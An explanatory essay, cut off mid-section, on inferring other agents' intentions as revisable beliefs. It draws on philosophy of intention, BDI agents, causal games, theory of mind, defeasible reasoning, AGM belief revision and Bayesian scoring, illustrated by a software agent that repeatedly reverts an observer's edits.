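# Inferring other agents' intentions as revisable beliefs, and inspecting their decision mechanisms directly

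## What another agent's intention is, and why it usually has to be inferred

Intention inference is working out what another agent is trying to do. Psychologists study how people and animals do it. Computer scientists work on it as plan recognition (finding the plan that a series of actions belongs to) and as opponent modelling (building a predictive model of another agent, rival or partner, from its behaviour). Game theorists face it whenever one player does not know what another wants. In each case, an observer sees some of what another agent does and forms a belief about its goal. That belief is defeasible, meaning that the observer has good grounds for it but later evidence, which philosophers call a defeater, can overturn it.

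The same action can have several explanations. Suppose two software agents work on the same codebase, and the observer edits a configuration file so that the program waits longer for a slow server. An hour later the other agent undoes the edit. The observer makes the change again, and the other agent undoes it again. Perhaps the other agent wants to obstruct the observer. Perhaps someone has told it to keep that file exactly as it was at the last release, so its instructions conflict with the observer's. Or it may be a simple script that restores the whole folder from a stored copy every hour and has no representation of anyone else. The sensible response is to protect the work in the first case, talk to whoever wrote the instructions in the second, and update the stored copy in the third.

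This case helps define some terms. An action is what the agent does at a given moment, such as the revert at two o'clock. A goal is a state of affairs it is trying to bring about, such as the file matching the release. A belief is something it takes to be true, such as that a release is due on Friday. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to and that guides its later choices. A policy is the complete rule for what it does in each situation it might face, including ones that never arise. The decision mechanism is whatever turns its information into actions, such as a written rule, a program or a trained network, and two different programs can follow the same policy.

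### Intention as commitment

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that an intention is more than a suitable combination of desires and beliefs, contrary to a long-standing view in philosophy. People settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive, and the plan then guides what they do in a way that their desires alone did not. Intentions must also be consistent in a way that desires need not be. A person who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot rationally intend both, because intentions have to fit together into a single plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true.

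This makes intentions worth inferring. An agent may have many conflicting desires, so knowing one of them predicts little, but knowing what it intends rules out some actions. If the reverting agent intends to keep the file at its release version, the observer can expect it to revert the next edit too, and not to start making its own edits.

An intentional act does not by itself show an observer what the agent intended. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player at two video games, steering a missile towards a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, but each target is so hard to hit that trying for both is reasonable. The player hits target 1, and surely does so intentionally. If it followed that the player had intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player had also intended to hit target 2, and it would be irrational to hold two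 intentions known to be incompatible. But the player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that someone who does a thing intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily that thing.

It can also be hard to tell an intended effect from a side effect. Singh's chapter *Intentions* repeats Bratman's case of a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that the school next door will blow up as well, but does not intend to destroy the school. Likewise, the reverting agent may intend to destroy the observer's work, or it may foresee the loss and not care about it. A single revert looks the same either way. The agent's later behavior distinguishes the two cases, because a committed agent tries again when it fails. If the observer saves a second copy of its work elsewhere, an obstructive agent has a reason to remove that copy too, while an agent that only wants the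 file to match the release does not.

Computer scientists built this picture into belief-desire-intention agents. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes an agent's beliefs as its information about its environment, its desires as its objectives and their priorities, and its intentions as the course of action it has currently chosen. The paper's example is a system for sequencing aircraft, which was being tested at Sydney airport at the time. The wind can change while the system is still calculating a landing order. Recalculating after every change may take too long, but if the system never recalculates, it will follow a plan that no longer makes sense. Storing the current plan as an intention lets the system keep to it and reconsider only when something significant changes.

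Designers choose how readily an agent reconsiders its intentions. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, and an open-minded agent does the same when its desires change. Suppose the observer leaves a note saying that the team has cancelled the release. If the reverts continue, that is weaker evidence of hostility than it looks, since an agent blindly committed to a harmless goal would also carry on. There is also no obvious point at which persistence becomes suspicious. Singh doubts that any purely qualitative rule settles how long an agent should stick to an intention.

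Whether the restoring script has an intention depends on how we define the word. On Bratman's account it has none, because it has no plans. Singh wants a less demanding definition that people can apply to systems whose internal design they do not know, including systems that merely react. This definition is harmless for predicting the next revert, but it misleads observers if they also expect other features of commitment, such as the script reconsidering after reading a note.

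### Actions and the rules that produce them

The difference between what an agent does and why it does it can be defined precisely. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents a game as a graph whose nodes, called object-level variables, are the chance events, decisions and payoffs that occur when agents play the game. The mechanised version of the graph gives each object-level variable a parent, called a mechanism variable, which determines how it gets its value. For a decision D, the mechanism variable is the decision rule, π(D | what the agent observes), which assigns a probability to each action given the agent's information. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules. The model also needs an assumption about how agents select their rules, for instance that each rule is a best response to the other agents' rules.

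The running example is a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system can see whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. If the worker and the firm each play a best response to the other, three kinds of outcome are possible. The last column of the table follows from the worker's rule.

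| Worker's rule | Hiring system's rule | Worker's expected payoff | Probability that a graduate is hard-working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never attend | Hire every non-graduate; hire graduates with any probability | 5 | No graduates |
| If lazy, never attend; if hard-working, attend half the time | Hire every graduate; hire non-graduates with probability 4/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Always attend | Hire every graduate; hire non-graduates with probability at most 3/5 | 3.5 | 1/2 |

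An observer that sees the worker go to university can eliminate only the first row, so the worker's expected payoff is either 4 or 3.5. An observer that sees the rule "always attend" can also eliminate the second row, which leaves 3.5. What the action reveals also depends on the rule, since a degree proves that the worker is hard-working under the rule in the second row but is no evidence of it under the rule in the third.

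The observer could infer this much only because the best-response assumption had already reduced the possibilities to three. Without that assumption, any rule that sometimes sends the worker to university would fit what the observer saw. Even seeing the worker's rule may not reveal how the hiring system treats non-graduates. When everyone attends university, no non-graduate applies, so the system's treatment of them could be anywhere from 0 to 3/5.

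The codebase has the same structure. Here is what each candidate rule does in three situations. The observer has so far seen only the first.

| Situation | Obstruct the observer | Keep the configuration file at its release version | Restore the folder from a stored copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer edits the configuration file | Revert | Revert | Revert |
| Observer edits a different file | Revert | Leave | Revert |
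| A colleague edits the configuration file | Leave | Revert | Revert |

Repeating the first situation ten times would produce ten reverts and still not separate the columns.

An action may also come from outside the agent's own rule. Hammond and colleagues point out that if someone forces the worker to attend university, an observer can't infer anything about the worker's temperament from attendance. Similarly, if an administrator rolled back files through the other agent's account, the revert would not be evidence of that agent's rule. Someone outside can also change the rule itself. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to changes that some agents can see and others cannot. If an operator rewrites the reverting agent's instructions without telling the observer, the observer keeps reasoning as if the old instructions still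 applied.

A decision rule does not fully describe a decision mechanism. Hammond and colleagues note that infinitely many deterministic procedures, each fed with some source of randomness, typically yield the same probabilities. The choice among these procedures can change the answers to counterfactual questions. If the other agent reverts half of all edits, the observer may know that rule exactly and still not know whether a particular reverted edit would have survived if it had come with an explanation.

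### Theory of mind

People routinely make inferences of this kind without graphs. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called this ability a theory of mind, which an individual has if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody observes such states directly and because the attributions can be used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The bananas were too high, too far outside the cage, behind a box, or behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She was right in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the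 cement blocks.

The result fits the idea that Sarah understood what the actor wanted. Premack and Woodruff could rule out simple matching of objects, since every scene contained every object, but she might still have been completing a familiar sequence or picking what she would do herself in the actor's place. They acknowledged that the experiment could not distinguish these explanations. Like any observer of another agent, they had only behavior to go on, in this case 24 choices that several mechanisms could have produced. They proposed varying the situation. For example, if Sarah chose only what she would do herself, changing the actor should not change her answers.

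The two dominant accounts of how people infer others' intentions are theory-theory and simulation theory. According to theory-theory, people apply everyday psychological generalisations, roughly as a scientist applies a theory. According to simulation theory, they use their own mind as a model, imagining what they would do with the other's beliefs and desires. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, applies both accounts to machines. On one reading, adopting theory-theory means choosing a class of cognitive models, such as belief-desire-intention models, and fitting the other agent to it. Cuzzolin recommends starting with simulation when the observer has no evidence yet about an agent.

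Simulation and theory go wrong in different ways. Simulation depends on the other mind being similar to the observer's. If a script keeps reverting a file, an observer that asks why it would do the same will come up with reasons, but the script has none. A theory can allow for scripts, but only if somebody thought to include them.

### Whether intentions can be seen

Both accounts assume that minds are hidden and that an observer must add something to what it perceives. Some philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, including Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, deny this. In *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (2008), Gallagher argues that we directly perceive other people's intentions and feelings.

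Gallagher and Varga (2013), in *Social Constraints on the Direct Perception of Emotions and Intentions*, divide intentions into distal ones, which come from deliberation (to buy a car next week), proximate ones, which fit the plan to the present situation (to take a taxi to the dealer), and motor ones, which lie in the movements themselves. They claim that we can directly perceive proximate and motor intentions, but allow that distal ones may have to be inferred. Someone absorbed in a problem who reaches for a cup of coffee may not have formed any prior intention to drink. The intention is in the reach itself, and an observer who looked for another one behind it would be inventing it.

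They also cite experiments. What a person means to do with an object changes how the hand moves towards it, and viewers can tell cooperative, competitive and solitary reaches apart with more than 70% accuracy. Viewers can still do this in the dark, when they see only points of light on the wrist and fingers. Participants chose from a short list of possible intentions, which makes the task easier than real life. Gallagher and Varga respond to this concern with a field study of people working together, who had no such list.

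Theory-theorists such as Lavelle, whom Gallagher and Varga quote, reply that mental states may be observable but that "one requires a theory in order to observe them". For example, training shapes what a radiologist sees in an X-ray, so they see a fracture where a layperson sees grey smudges. Gallagher and Varga accept that social perception can be wrong, but argue that this does not make it indirect, since people misperceive ordinary objects too. They also accept that culture influences social perception, citing research on racial bias and dehumanisation.

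The dispute is still open. Meyer and Baggs (2025), in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, report that the assumption of hidden mental states still dominates and that the direct view has no agreed research programme. On either view, an observer's judgement can be mistaken and its background beliefs can shape what it sees, so an intention it seems to see directly needs to be as open to revision as one it inferred. The direct view is also hard to apply in the codebase, because the observer sees a list of changed lines and times instead of a movement such as a reaching hand. The intention it is looking for is also closer to a distal intention than to a motor one.

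### Behaviour, statements and inspection

The observer can draw on three sources of evidence, of which behaviour is the one it nearly always has. How much it can learn from behaviour depends on how much the candidate rules' predictions differ in the situations that come up, so it may learn more from a colleague's edit to the configuration file than from ten more edits of its own.

The observer can also ask the other agent, or read what it has written. But writing a message is another action, an object-level variable produced by a rule of its own. Suppose each revert carries the message "restoring release configuration". The agent with conflicting instructions would write this because it is true, the obstructive agent might write it to hide its intention, and the script's author might have written it into the script years ago. A statement helps to the extent that the agent would have said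 something else if its intention had been different.

Inspection means looking at the mechanism by opening the script, reading the agent's instructions, or examining the inside of a trained network. Game theorists have studied the extreme case, in which programs read one another's source code before acting, under the name "program equilibrium". Inspecting the hourly script settles the question in a minute. Inspecting an agent that works from instructions may reveal the rule but not its purpose, because a careful release manager and someone who wanted the observer's changes to fail would both write "keep this file at its release version".

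## How to record an inferred intention so that it can be withdrawn

The observer in the codebase usually has to act before it can open the script or read the instructions of the other agent, B. Suppose that after three reverts the observer concludes that B wants to obstruct it. The observer will want to keep that conclusion because tomorrow's choices depend on it, but if it keeps nothing else, it can't tell which later discoveries should make it withdraw the conclusion.

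### When more information removes a conclusion

Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The inference from three reverts to an intention to obstruct is not monotonic, because one more fact can remove the conclusion without changing what the observer saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. A logic for such reasoning has to be non-monotonic.

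In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes someone who has seen many white swans, concludes that all swans are white, and then sees a black one in Australia. This person has to withdraw the conclusion but can keep every earlier observation. With a deductive argument, by contrast, rejecting the conclusion requires rejecting at least one premise.

Philosophers took the word "defeasible" from law. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that exceptional circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the facts meet the standard definition of one. Computer scientists came to the idea separately, while trying to make machines predict the effects of actions. A robot that walks towards a light switch has to presume that the switch will still be there when it arrives. It can't deduce this, because nobody can list everything that might move a switch.

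### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The observer's premise is that B reverted the same edit three times, and its conclusion is that B wants to obstruct the observer. The inference relies on the generalisation that agents that keep reverting an edit usually mean to block it. Pollock distinguishes two kinds of information that can defeat an inference like this.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose B's operator sends the observer a copy of B's instructions, which are to keep the configuration file at its release version no matter who edits it. The observer now has a reason to believe B is not trying to obstruct the observer.

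An undercutting defeater instead gives a reason to doubt the inference. Suppose the observer learns that the repository automatically reverts any edit that fails its tests, and that the observer's three edits all failed. The reverts would have happened whatever B wanted, so they are no longer evidence of B's intentions, hostile or friendly. The observer should go back to what it believed about B before the first revert.

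The difference matters most when the observer has other grounds for the conclusion. If B also deleted the observer's backup copy, the discovery about failed tests doesn't weaken that evidence, so some suspicion remains reasonable. The instructions count against the conclusion however the observer reached it. Pollock notes that a rebutting defeater bears on every defeasible inference to the same conclusion. Rebuttal also works in both directions, so the deleted backup is a reason to doubt the operator's account.

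A defeater can itself be defeated. If the observer finds that the team switched on automatic reverting only after the third revert, the original argument holds again. The observer should therefore keep a record of each defeated argument, together with whatever defeated it.

Sometimes two reasons conflict. If one reliable person reports rain and another denies it, Pollock advises believing neither. That works when the reasons are equally good, but often they aren't. Pollock concedes that an earlier account of how to weigh stronger reasons against weaker ones was wrong, and that a later one only "may be correct".

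The observer can also never declare a conclusion safe from defeat. Further reasoning can turn up a defeater even without new evidence. For a language as rich as predicate logic, no mechanical procedure can confirm in general that no defeater exists, so an agent that waited for confirmation might wait forever.

### Default rules with exceptions

The simplest way to store a defeasible inference is as a default rule, which Ray Reiter introduced in 1980. The observer could adopt the rule that an agent who keeps reverting the same edit wants to obstruct the editor, as long as this is consistent with everything else the observer knows. When the operator's message gives the observer reason to believe the opposite, the rule no longer applies and the observer withdraws the conclusion.

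Undercutting needs more care. "Failed tests triggered the reverts" is consistent with "B wants to obstruct me", so the conclusion passes the consistency check unless whoever wrote the rule listed automatic reverts as an exception. A default rule thus allows its conclusion to be withdrawn in the cases its author foresaw, but provides no way to withdraw the rule itself. If most reverts in this repository are automatic, the rule is a bad generalisation, and adding exceptions one at a time is a slow way to find that out.

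Falappa, García and Simari, in *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*, make the rules revisable too. Their agent keeps strict rules apart from defeasible ones. It receives new information with an explanation and may reject that information. If it accepts information that contradicts a strict rule, it can keep the old rule as a defeasible one. For example, an agent that believed all metals were solid and then learns that mercury is a liquid metal can still presume that the next metal it encounters is solid.

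Their agent answers a query with yes, no, undecided or unknown. "Undecided" means neither the statement nor its negation has an undefeated argument for it, and "unknown" means the statement is not part of the agent's language. An observer that is undecided about B's hostility should look for more evidence, but one that can't express "B is a script" needs a new term.

### Belief sets and the AGM postulates

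In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) developed what became the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains all its logical consequences, written Cn(K). Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p while keeping the result consistent, usually by contracting by ¬p and then adding p: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

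The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revision.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what p and its old beliefs imply |
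| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds p |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Consistent information never leaves the agent with a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates cover conjunctions. Together they require that K ∗ (p & q) = (K ∗ p) + q whenever q is consistent with K ∗ p.

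An AGM agent can withdraw any belief that isn't a logical truth, including its generalisation about what reverts mean. But the postulates don't settle which beliefs it should give up. They even permit an agent that, whenever a new sentence contradicts its beliefs, discards all its old beliefs and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. Theorists therefore add a ranking, called epistemic entrenchment, under which the agent first gives up the beliefs that explain least.

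The success postulate is awkward for an observer of other agents, because if B writes "I am not trying to obstruct you", an AGM observer has to believe it. Later variants drop the postulate, for instance by having the observer accept only sentences from a set it considers credible.

A belief set also doesn't record why the agent believes what it does. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob thinks that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Theorists represent this difference with a belief base, which contains only the beliefs that the agent holds independently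 of other beliefs.

The observer faces the same problem. Let r stand for "B chose to make the reverts" and h for "B wants to obstruct me". Each row of the table gives a belief base, and all three have the same logical consequences. The observer then learns that r is false, because failed tests triggered the reverts.

| Stored sentences | Attitude to h after learning that r is false |
| --- | --- |
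| r; h | Still believes it |
| r; h if and only if r | Believes it is false |
| r; if r, then h | Neither believes nor disbelieves it |

The last row gives the appropriate response to an undercutting defeater. The observer can respond this way only if it has stored the link from the grounds to the conclusion.

Belief bases also stop a withdrawn accusation from coming back by accident. AGM contraction obeys a further postulate, Recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it again restores everything lost with it. Contraction on a belief base doesn't have to obey Recovery. The encyclopedia's counterexample to the postulate is someone who believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. They learn something that makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. When they later learn that George is a shoplifter,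 and so a criminal, Recovery brings back the belief that he is a mass murderer. Under Recovery, an observer that had cleared B of sabotage could similarly come to believe the accusation again after B broke a formatting rule.

### Probabilities, and why zero and one are traps

The observer can also spread probability over B's possible intentions. It can then weaken a belief by degrees, and a single unreliable message need not overturn everything. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

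P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

If P(h) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 for any evidence that the observer thought possible. If P(h) is 1, every rival has probability 0, so P(e) equals P(e | h) and the result is still 1. If the observer then sees something that h rules out, the rule gives 0/0, which is undefined. Suppose an observer gives "B is a script" a probability of 0.001, then sees evidence that is a thousand times likelier if B is a script than if it isn't. Its probability rises to about one half, but if it had rounded the 0.001 down to 0, it would have stayed at 0. Leaving a rival off the list has the same effect. AGM revision doesn't have this problem, since an agent can always accept a consistent sentence that it had fully disbelieved.

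Like a belief set, a stored probability doesn't show what evidence it came from. If the observer has stored a probability of 0.8 for "B wants to obstruct me" and then learns about the failed tests, it can't remove the reverts' contribution unless it also kept the evidence and the likelihoods it used.

Pollock rejects the Bayesian approach altogether, arguing that under it a pollster could never be justified in reporting the results of 100 interviews, because someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent premises can be only 37% sure of all of them together. Pollock also objects that an agent with 300 beliefs would need to store about 10^90 conditional probabilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. This storage objection is weaker than Pollock suggests, because designers of probabilistic models assume that most variables are independent of one another given a few others,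 so they don't store most of these numbers. The objection hardly matters when there are only three or four rival explanations of B's reverts.

### Was the observer wrong, or did B change its mind?

So far the new information has shown that the observer was mistaken about B. But B might instead have wanted to obstruct the observer on Monday and stopped wanting to on Tuesday. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update adjusts beliefs to match a world that has changed. They argued that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe update.

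Their best-known example is a table with either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Aravanis (2021) describes it as a case where AGM revision gives unreasonable results. The example applies directly to intentions. On Monday the observer knows that B intends to hold exactly one file at its release version, either the configuration file or the test file. On Tuesday a message about the configuration file arrives.

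If the message reads "on Monday B was holding the configuration file", the observer should revise its belief, because B was not holding the test file on Monday. Unless something has changed since, the observer can edit the test file.

If the message reads "this morning B was told to start holding the configuration file", the observer should update. B may already have been holding the test file and may now be holding both. An observer that revises instead concludes that the test file is free, edits it, and may lose the work. This error comes from the Vacuity postulate. The message doesn't contradict anything the observer believed, so the postulate requires it to keep "exactly one file" and add the new sentence, and these together imply that B is not holding the test file.

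Attaching a time to each belief prevents the mistake. Together, "exactly one file, on Monday" and "the configuration file, on Tuesday" don't imply anything about the test file.

The distinction also affects which past conclusions the observer can keep. If it was wrong about B, it needs to recheck everything it concluded from the mistake, such as that B deleted the backup out of malice, but if B changed its mind, those conclusions can stand. Often the observer only sees the reverts stop, which is consistent with both explanations, so it needs to look for an event that could have changed B's mind, such as new instructions. The formal theory of update doesn't settle such cases either. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

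### How B revises its own beliefs and intentions

B's intentions depend on its beliefs, so an observer that understands how B revises its beliefs can better predict its intentions. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) models an agent that revises both and whose actions have uncertain results. In the paper's example, Theo has $5 and intends to go to an obscure concert, for which a ticket costs $5. He is at least 90% likely to get in if he goes to the ticket office, and at most 1% likely if he stays at home and hopes for a free ticket in the post.

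Theo then forms a new intention, to buy a $5 drink at the concert or elsewhere. Both intentions could succeed if a free ticket arrives, so they are logically consistent with Theo's beliefs. Motamed and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which an intention is coherent with an agent's beliefs only if, in some situation compatible with those beliefs, the agent has a policy that achieves the intention with probability greater than a threshold θ. With θ at 0.05, Theo can't keep both intentions, so adopting the intention to buy a drink means dropping the intention to attend the concert. News that the band has become famous overnight would also end the intention to attend, because tickets would almost certainly be gone.

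In this model the agent revises its beliefs first, and then revises its intentions in light of them. The observer can borrow one simple method for revising beliefs. The agent keeps a list of progressively weaker versions of what it believes and, when new information arrives, adopts the strongest version consistent with it. The observer's list might run from "B reverts my edits to obstruct me" through "B reverts my edits on purpose" to "my edits get reverted". The operator's message would move the observer to the second version, and news of the failed tests would move it to the third.

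The model describes an agent's own intentions, and an observer who wants to apply it to B has to guess B's threshold.

In *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, Nittka and Booth (2008) model an agent as having core beliefs it never gives up and a history of what it has heard. The agent forms its current beliefs by starting from the core and going back through the history from the newest item, keeping each item that is consistent with what it has kept so far. An observer who sees some of what the agent hears and some of what it believes afterwards can look for a starting state that explains both.

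If one such state exists, infinitely many do, and they can contradict one another. Suppose B believes that the release is going ahead. A colleague tells B that it is off, and then that the configuration file is free to edit if and only if the release is off. Afterwards the observer learns only that B believes either the file is free or the release is going ahead. B may have accepted the cancellation and now think the file is free. B may instead hold it as a core belief that the release is going ahead, in which case B rejected the cancellation and thinks the file is still frozen. The record fits both states, but they give opposite predictions about whether B would think the observer's next edit to the file is allowed.

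Nittka and Booth call a conclusion safe if it holds under every explanation. To test one, the observer assumes the opposite and checks whether any explanation is still possible. "B thinks the file is free" fails this test. Few conclusions pass, even though Nittka and Booth simplify the problem by assuming that the world stays the same, the agent is sincere, and the observer knows how the agent revises its beliefs. They also deal only with beliefs, and an intention adds another unknown.

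### What to write down

A usable record has to keep what these methods need. For the codebase it could look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Attributed intention | B intends to undo my edits to the configuration file in order to obstruct me |
| Grounds | Three reverts in Monday's change log, on the assumption that B chose to make them |
| Rivals | B has instructions to hold the file at its release version; a script restores the folder from a stored copy |
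| What would defeat it | Rebutting: B also reverts a colleague's edit to the file. Undercutting: something else triggered the reverts |
| Expiry | Thursday, or as soon as B's instructions change |

The assumption listed under "grounds" is the link that the belief base needed. Each rival should have a probability above zero, however small. An observer who writes down the defeaters in advance knows what to look for and will find it harder to explain them away later.

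Pollock's work on how beliefs age gives one way to choose an expiry date. A rational agent presumes that things stay as they were, but this presumption weakens with time. If ρ is the probability that something true on one day is still true on the next, Pollock's probability that it holds after t days is ½(2ρ − 1)^t + ½. With ρ at 0.9, that gives 82% after two days, 66% after five and 55% after ten. An observer that wants to be at least 75% sure should recheck after three days. Even three days is too long, because the formula treats B as equally likely to take up the intention and to drop it on any given day, and few agents take up obstruction that readily. An observation can also end the presumption early. If B leaves an edit alone on Wednesday, Monday's reverts no longer support a prediction that B will revert edits on Thursday.

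Suppose the observer had written only "agent B is hostile". When it learns about the failed tests on Tuesday, it has no reason to reopen the question, because nothing in the note connects B's hostility to the reverts, as in the first row of the table of belief bases. The note lists no other explanations, so the observer doesn't think to check for a script, and in effect it has given "hostile" a probability of one. The note has no date, so the observer may still rely on it after the instructions that caused the reverts no longer apply. The note is also little help in predicting what B will do, since a hostile agent might revert files, delete backups or do nothing.

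An observer that relies on the note and takes B's hostility as given may also read B's next polite message as a trick and count it as further evidence of hostility. The same can happen with the notes that a language-model agent keeps between sessions. With the full record, the observer would see that the only evidence against B is still three reverts from Monday.

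## How to list candidate explanations and score them against actions

The record on agent B lists three explanations for the reverts: obstruction, conflicting instructions and an unaware script. To give each a probability, the observer has to judge how plausible it was before the reverts and how likely the reverts would be if it were true. The observer can only make the second judgement if the explanation is specific enough to predict actions. "B is difficult" doesn't make any action more likely than another, so no revert counts for or against it.

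### What a candidate explanation contains

With a short list of complete guesses, the observer can learn something from each revert. The alternative is to count how often B reverts in each kind of situation. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, call this policy reconstruction and warn that it may take many observations to yield a useful model. If B's choice depends on the last n events, and each event can take m values, the observer may have to estimate m^n separate sets of frequencies. With five events that can each take four values, that is 1,024 sets, and the observer has seen three reverts.

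The guesses can take several forms. The table draws mainly on the survey's account of what each needs and costs.

| Form of candidate | What the observer must supply | Main advantage | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal in a plan library | The possible goals and the steps that lead to each | Shows where a series of actions is heading | Writing the library is tedious, and it may omit the plan in use |
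| Reward function | The features the agent might care about | Predicts choices in situations the observer has never seen | Assumes that the agent's choices serve its preferences |
| Type | A complete rule for choosing actions, which can be a black-box program | Needs few observations if the right type is on the list | Predicts wrongly if the right type is missing, and the probabilities don't reveal this |
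| Full model with its own beliefs | What the agent believes, including about the observer | Can predict an agent that reasons about the observer | Heavy computation, and an assumption that the agent is rational |

A plan library breaks a goal such as "publish the release" into steps, and those steps into smaller ones, down to actions the observer can see. The observer then looks for plans that contain every action seen so far and follow the library's rules about order. The number of such plans can grow exponentially. Libraries often specify only part of the order, so the observer may know which actions are coming without knowing which comes next. Most of these methods also assume that the agent doesn't know it is being watched, so they suit an automated script better than an agent trying to hide sabotage.

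If the candidate explanations are reward functions, the observer assumes that B is maximising a reward and infers which one. Researchers usually write the function as a weighted sum of features. For B, the features might be how closely the file matches the release and how much of the observer's work survives. An intention to obstruct would be a negative weight on the survival of the observer's work. The weights would also predict what B does with files it has never touched.

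A type takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each available action. It can be a handwritten rule, a network trained on earlier agents, or a program that learns. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Barrett and colleagues in a game where agents chase a target around a grid. The method could do well even when the true types were missing, as long as the list included sufficiently similar ones. But a black-box type predicts only actions, not the intentions behind them, so "obstruction" is just the observer's label for a program that reverts a lot.

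Models in which B has beliefs about the observer raise separate problems, which a later section covers. The three explanations of the reverts are easiest to treat as types, because the script has no goals or preferences to infer.

### Scoring the three reverts

The observer applies Bayes' rule as with a single hypothesis. For each type, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if that type is true, then divides the product by the sum of the products for all types.

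Suppose the observer starts with probabilities of 0.10 for obstruction, 0.60 for conflicting instructions and 0.30 for an unaware script, because sabotage is rare on this team and conflicting instructions are common. An obstructive agent would revert any given edit with probability 0.9. An agent with conflicting instructions would revert it with probability 0.6, because it has other work and misses some edits. The script would revert it with probability 0.3, because it runs only when the server is idle.

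| | Obstruction | Conflicting instructions | Unaware script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability of one revert | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of three reverts | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.027 |
| Prior × probability of three reverts | 0.0729 | 0.1296 | 0.0081 |
| Posterior | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The observer that concluded after three reverts that B was hostile had picked the second most likely explanation. Its suspicion had some basis, since the probability of obstruction had more than tripled. If the reverts continue, obstruction becomes more likely than conflicting instructions at the fifth revert, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.44. The prior matters a great deal with so little evidence. If the observer had started by giving each explanation a probability of one third, three reverts would have raised the probability of obstruction to 0.75.

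Multiplying 0.3 by itself three times assumes that the script's reverts are independent, which is right if the server is idle at random moments. But the 0.3 might instead be the probability that the script's stored copy includes this file. If it does, the script reverts every edit, and otherwise it reverts none. Three reverts in a row then have a probability of 0.3 under the script explanation instead of 0.027, and the posterior becomes 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31. The script is a plausible explanation again, although the probability of any single revert is still 0.3.

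The same arithmetic shows the difference between the two kinds of defeater. In the undercutting case, where failed tests triggered all three reverts, the three likelihoods are equal. They cancel when the observer divides by the total, so the posterior returns to the prior of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. If failed tests explain only one revert, the other two still count, and the posterior is 0.25, 0.67 and 0.08.

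A rebutting defeater adds a new likelihood and leaves the old ones unchanged. If B also reverts a colleague's edit to the file, the observer might give that a probability of 0.05 under obstruction and keep 0.6 and 0.3 for the other explanations. When the observer updates the posterior from the first three reverts, the probability of obstruction falls to 0.04, below its prior, and that of conflicting instructions rises to 0.93.

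These figures only compare the listed explanations with one another, so checking whether the true explanation is missing takes a separate test.

### Deriving the likelihoods from goals

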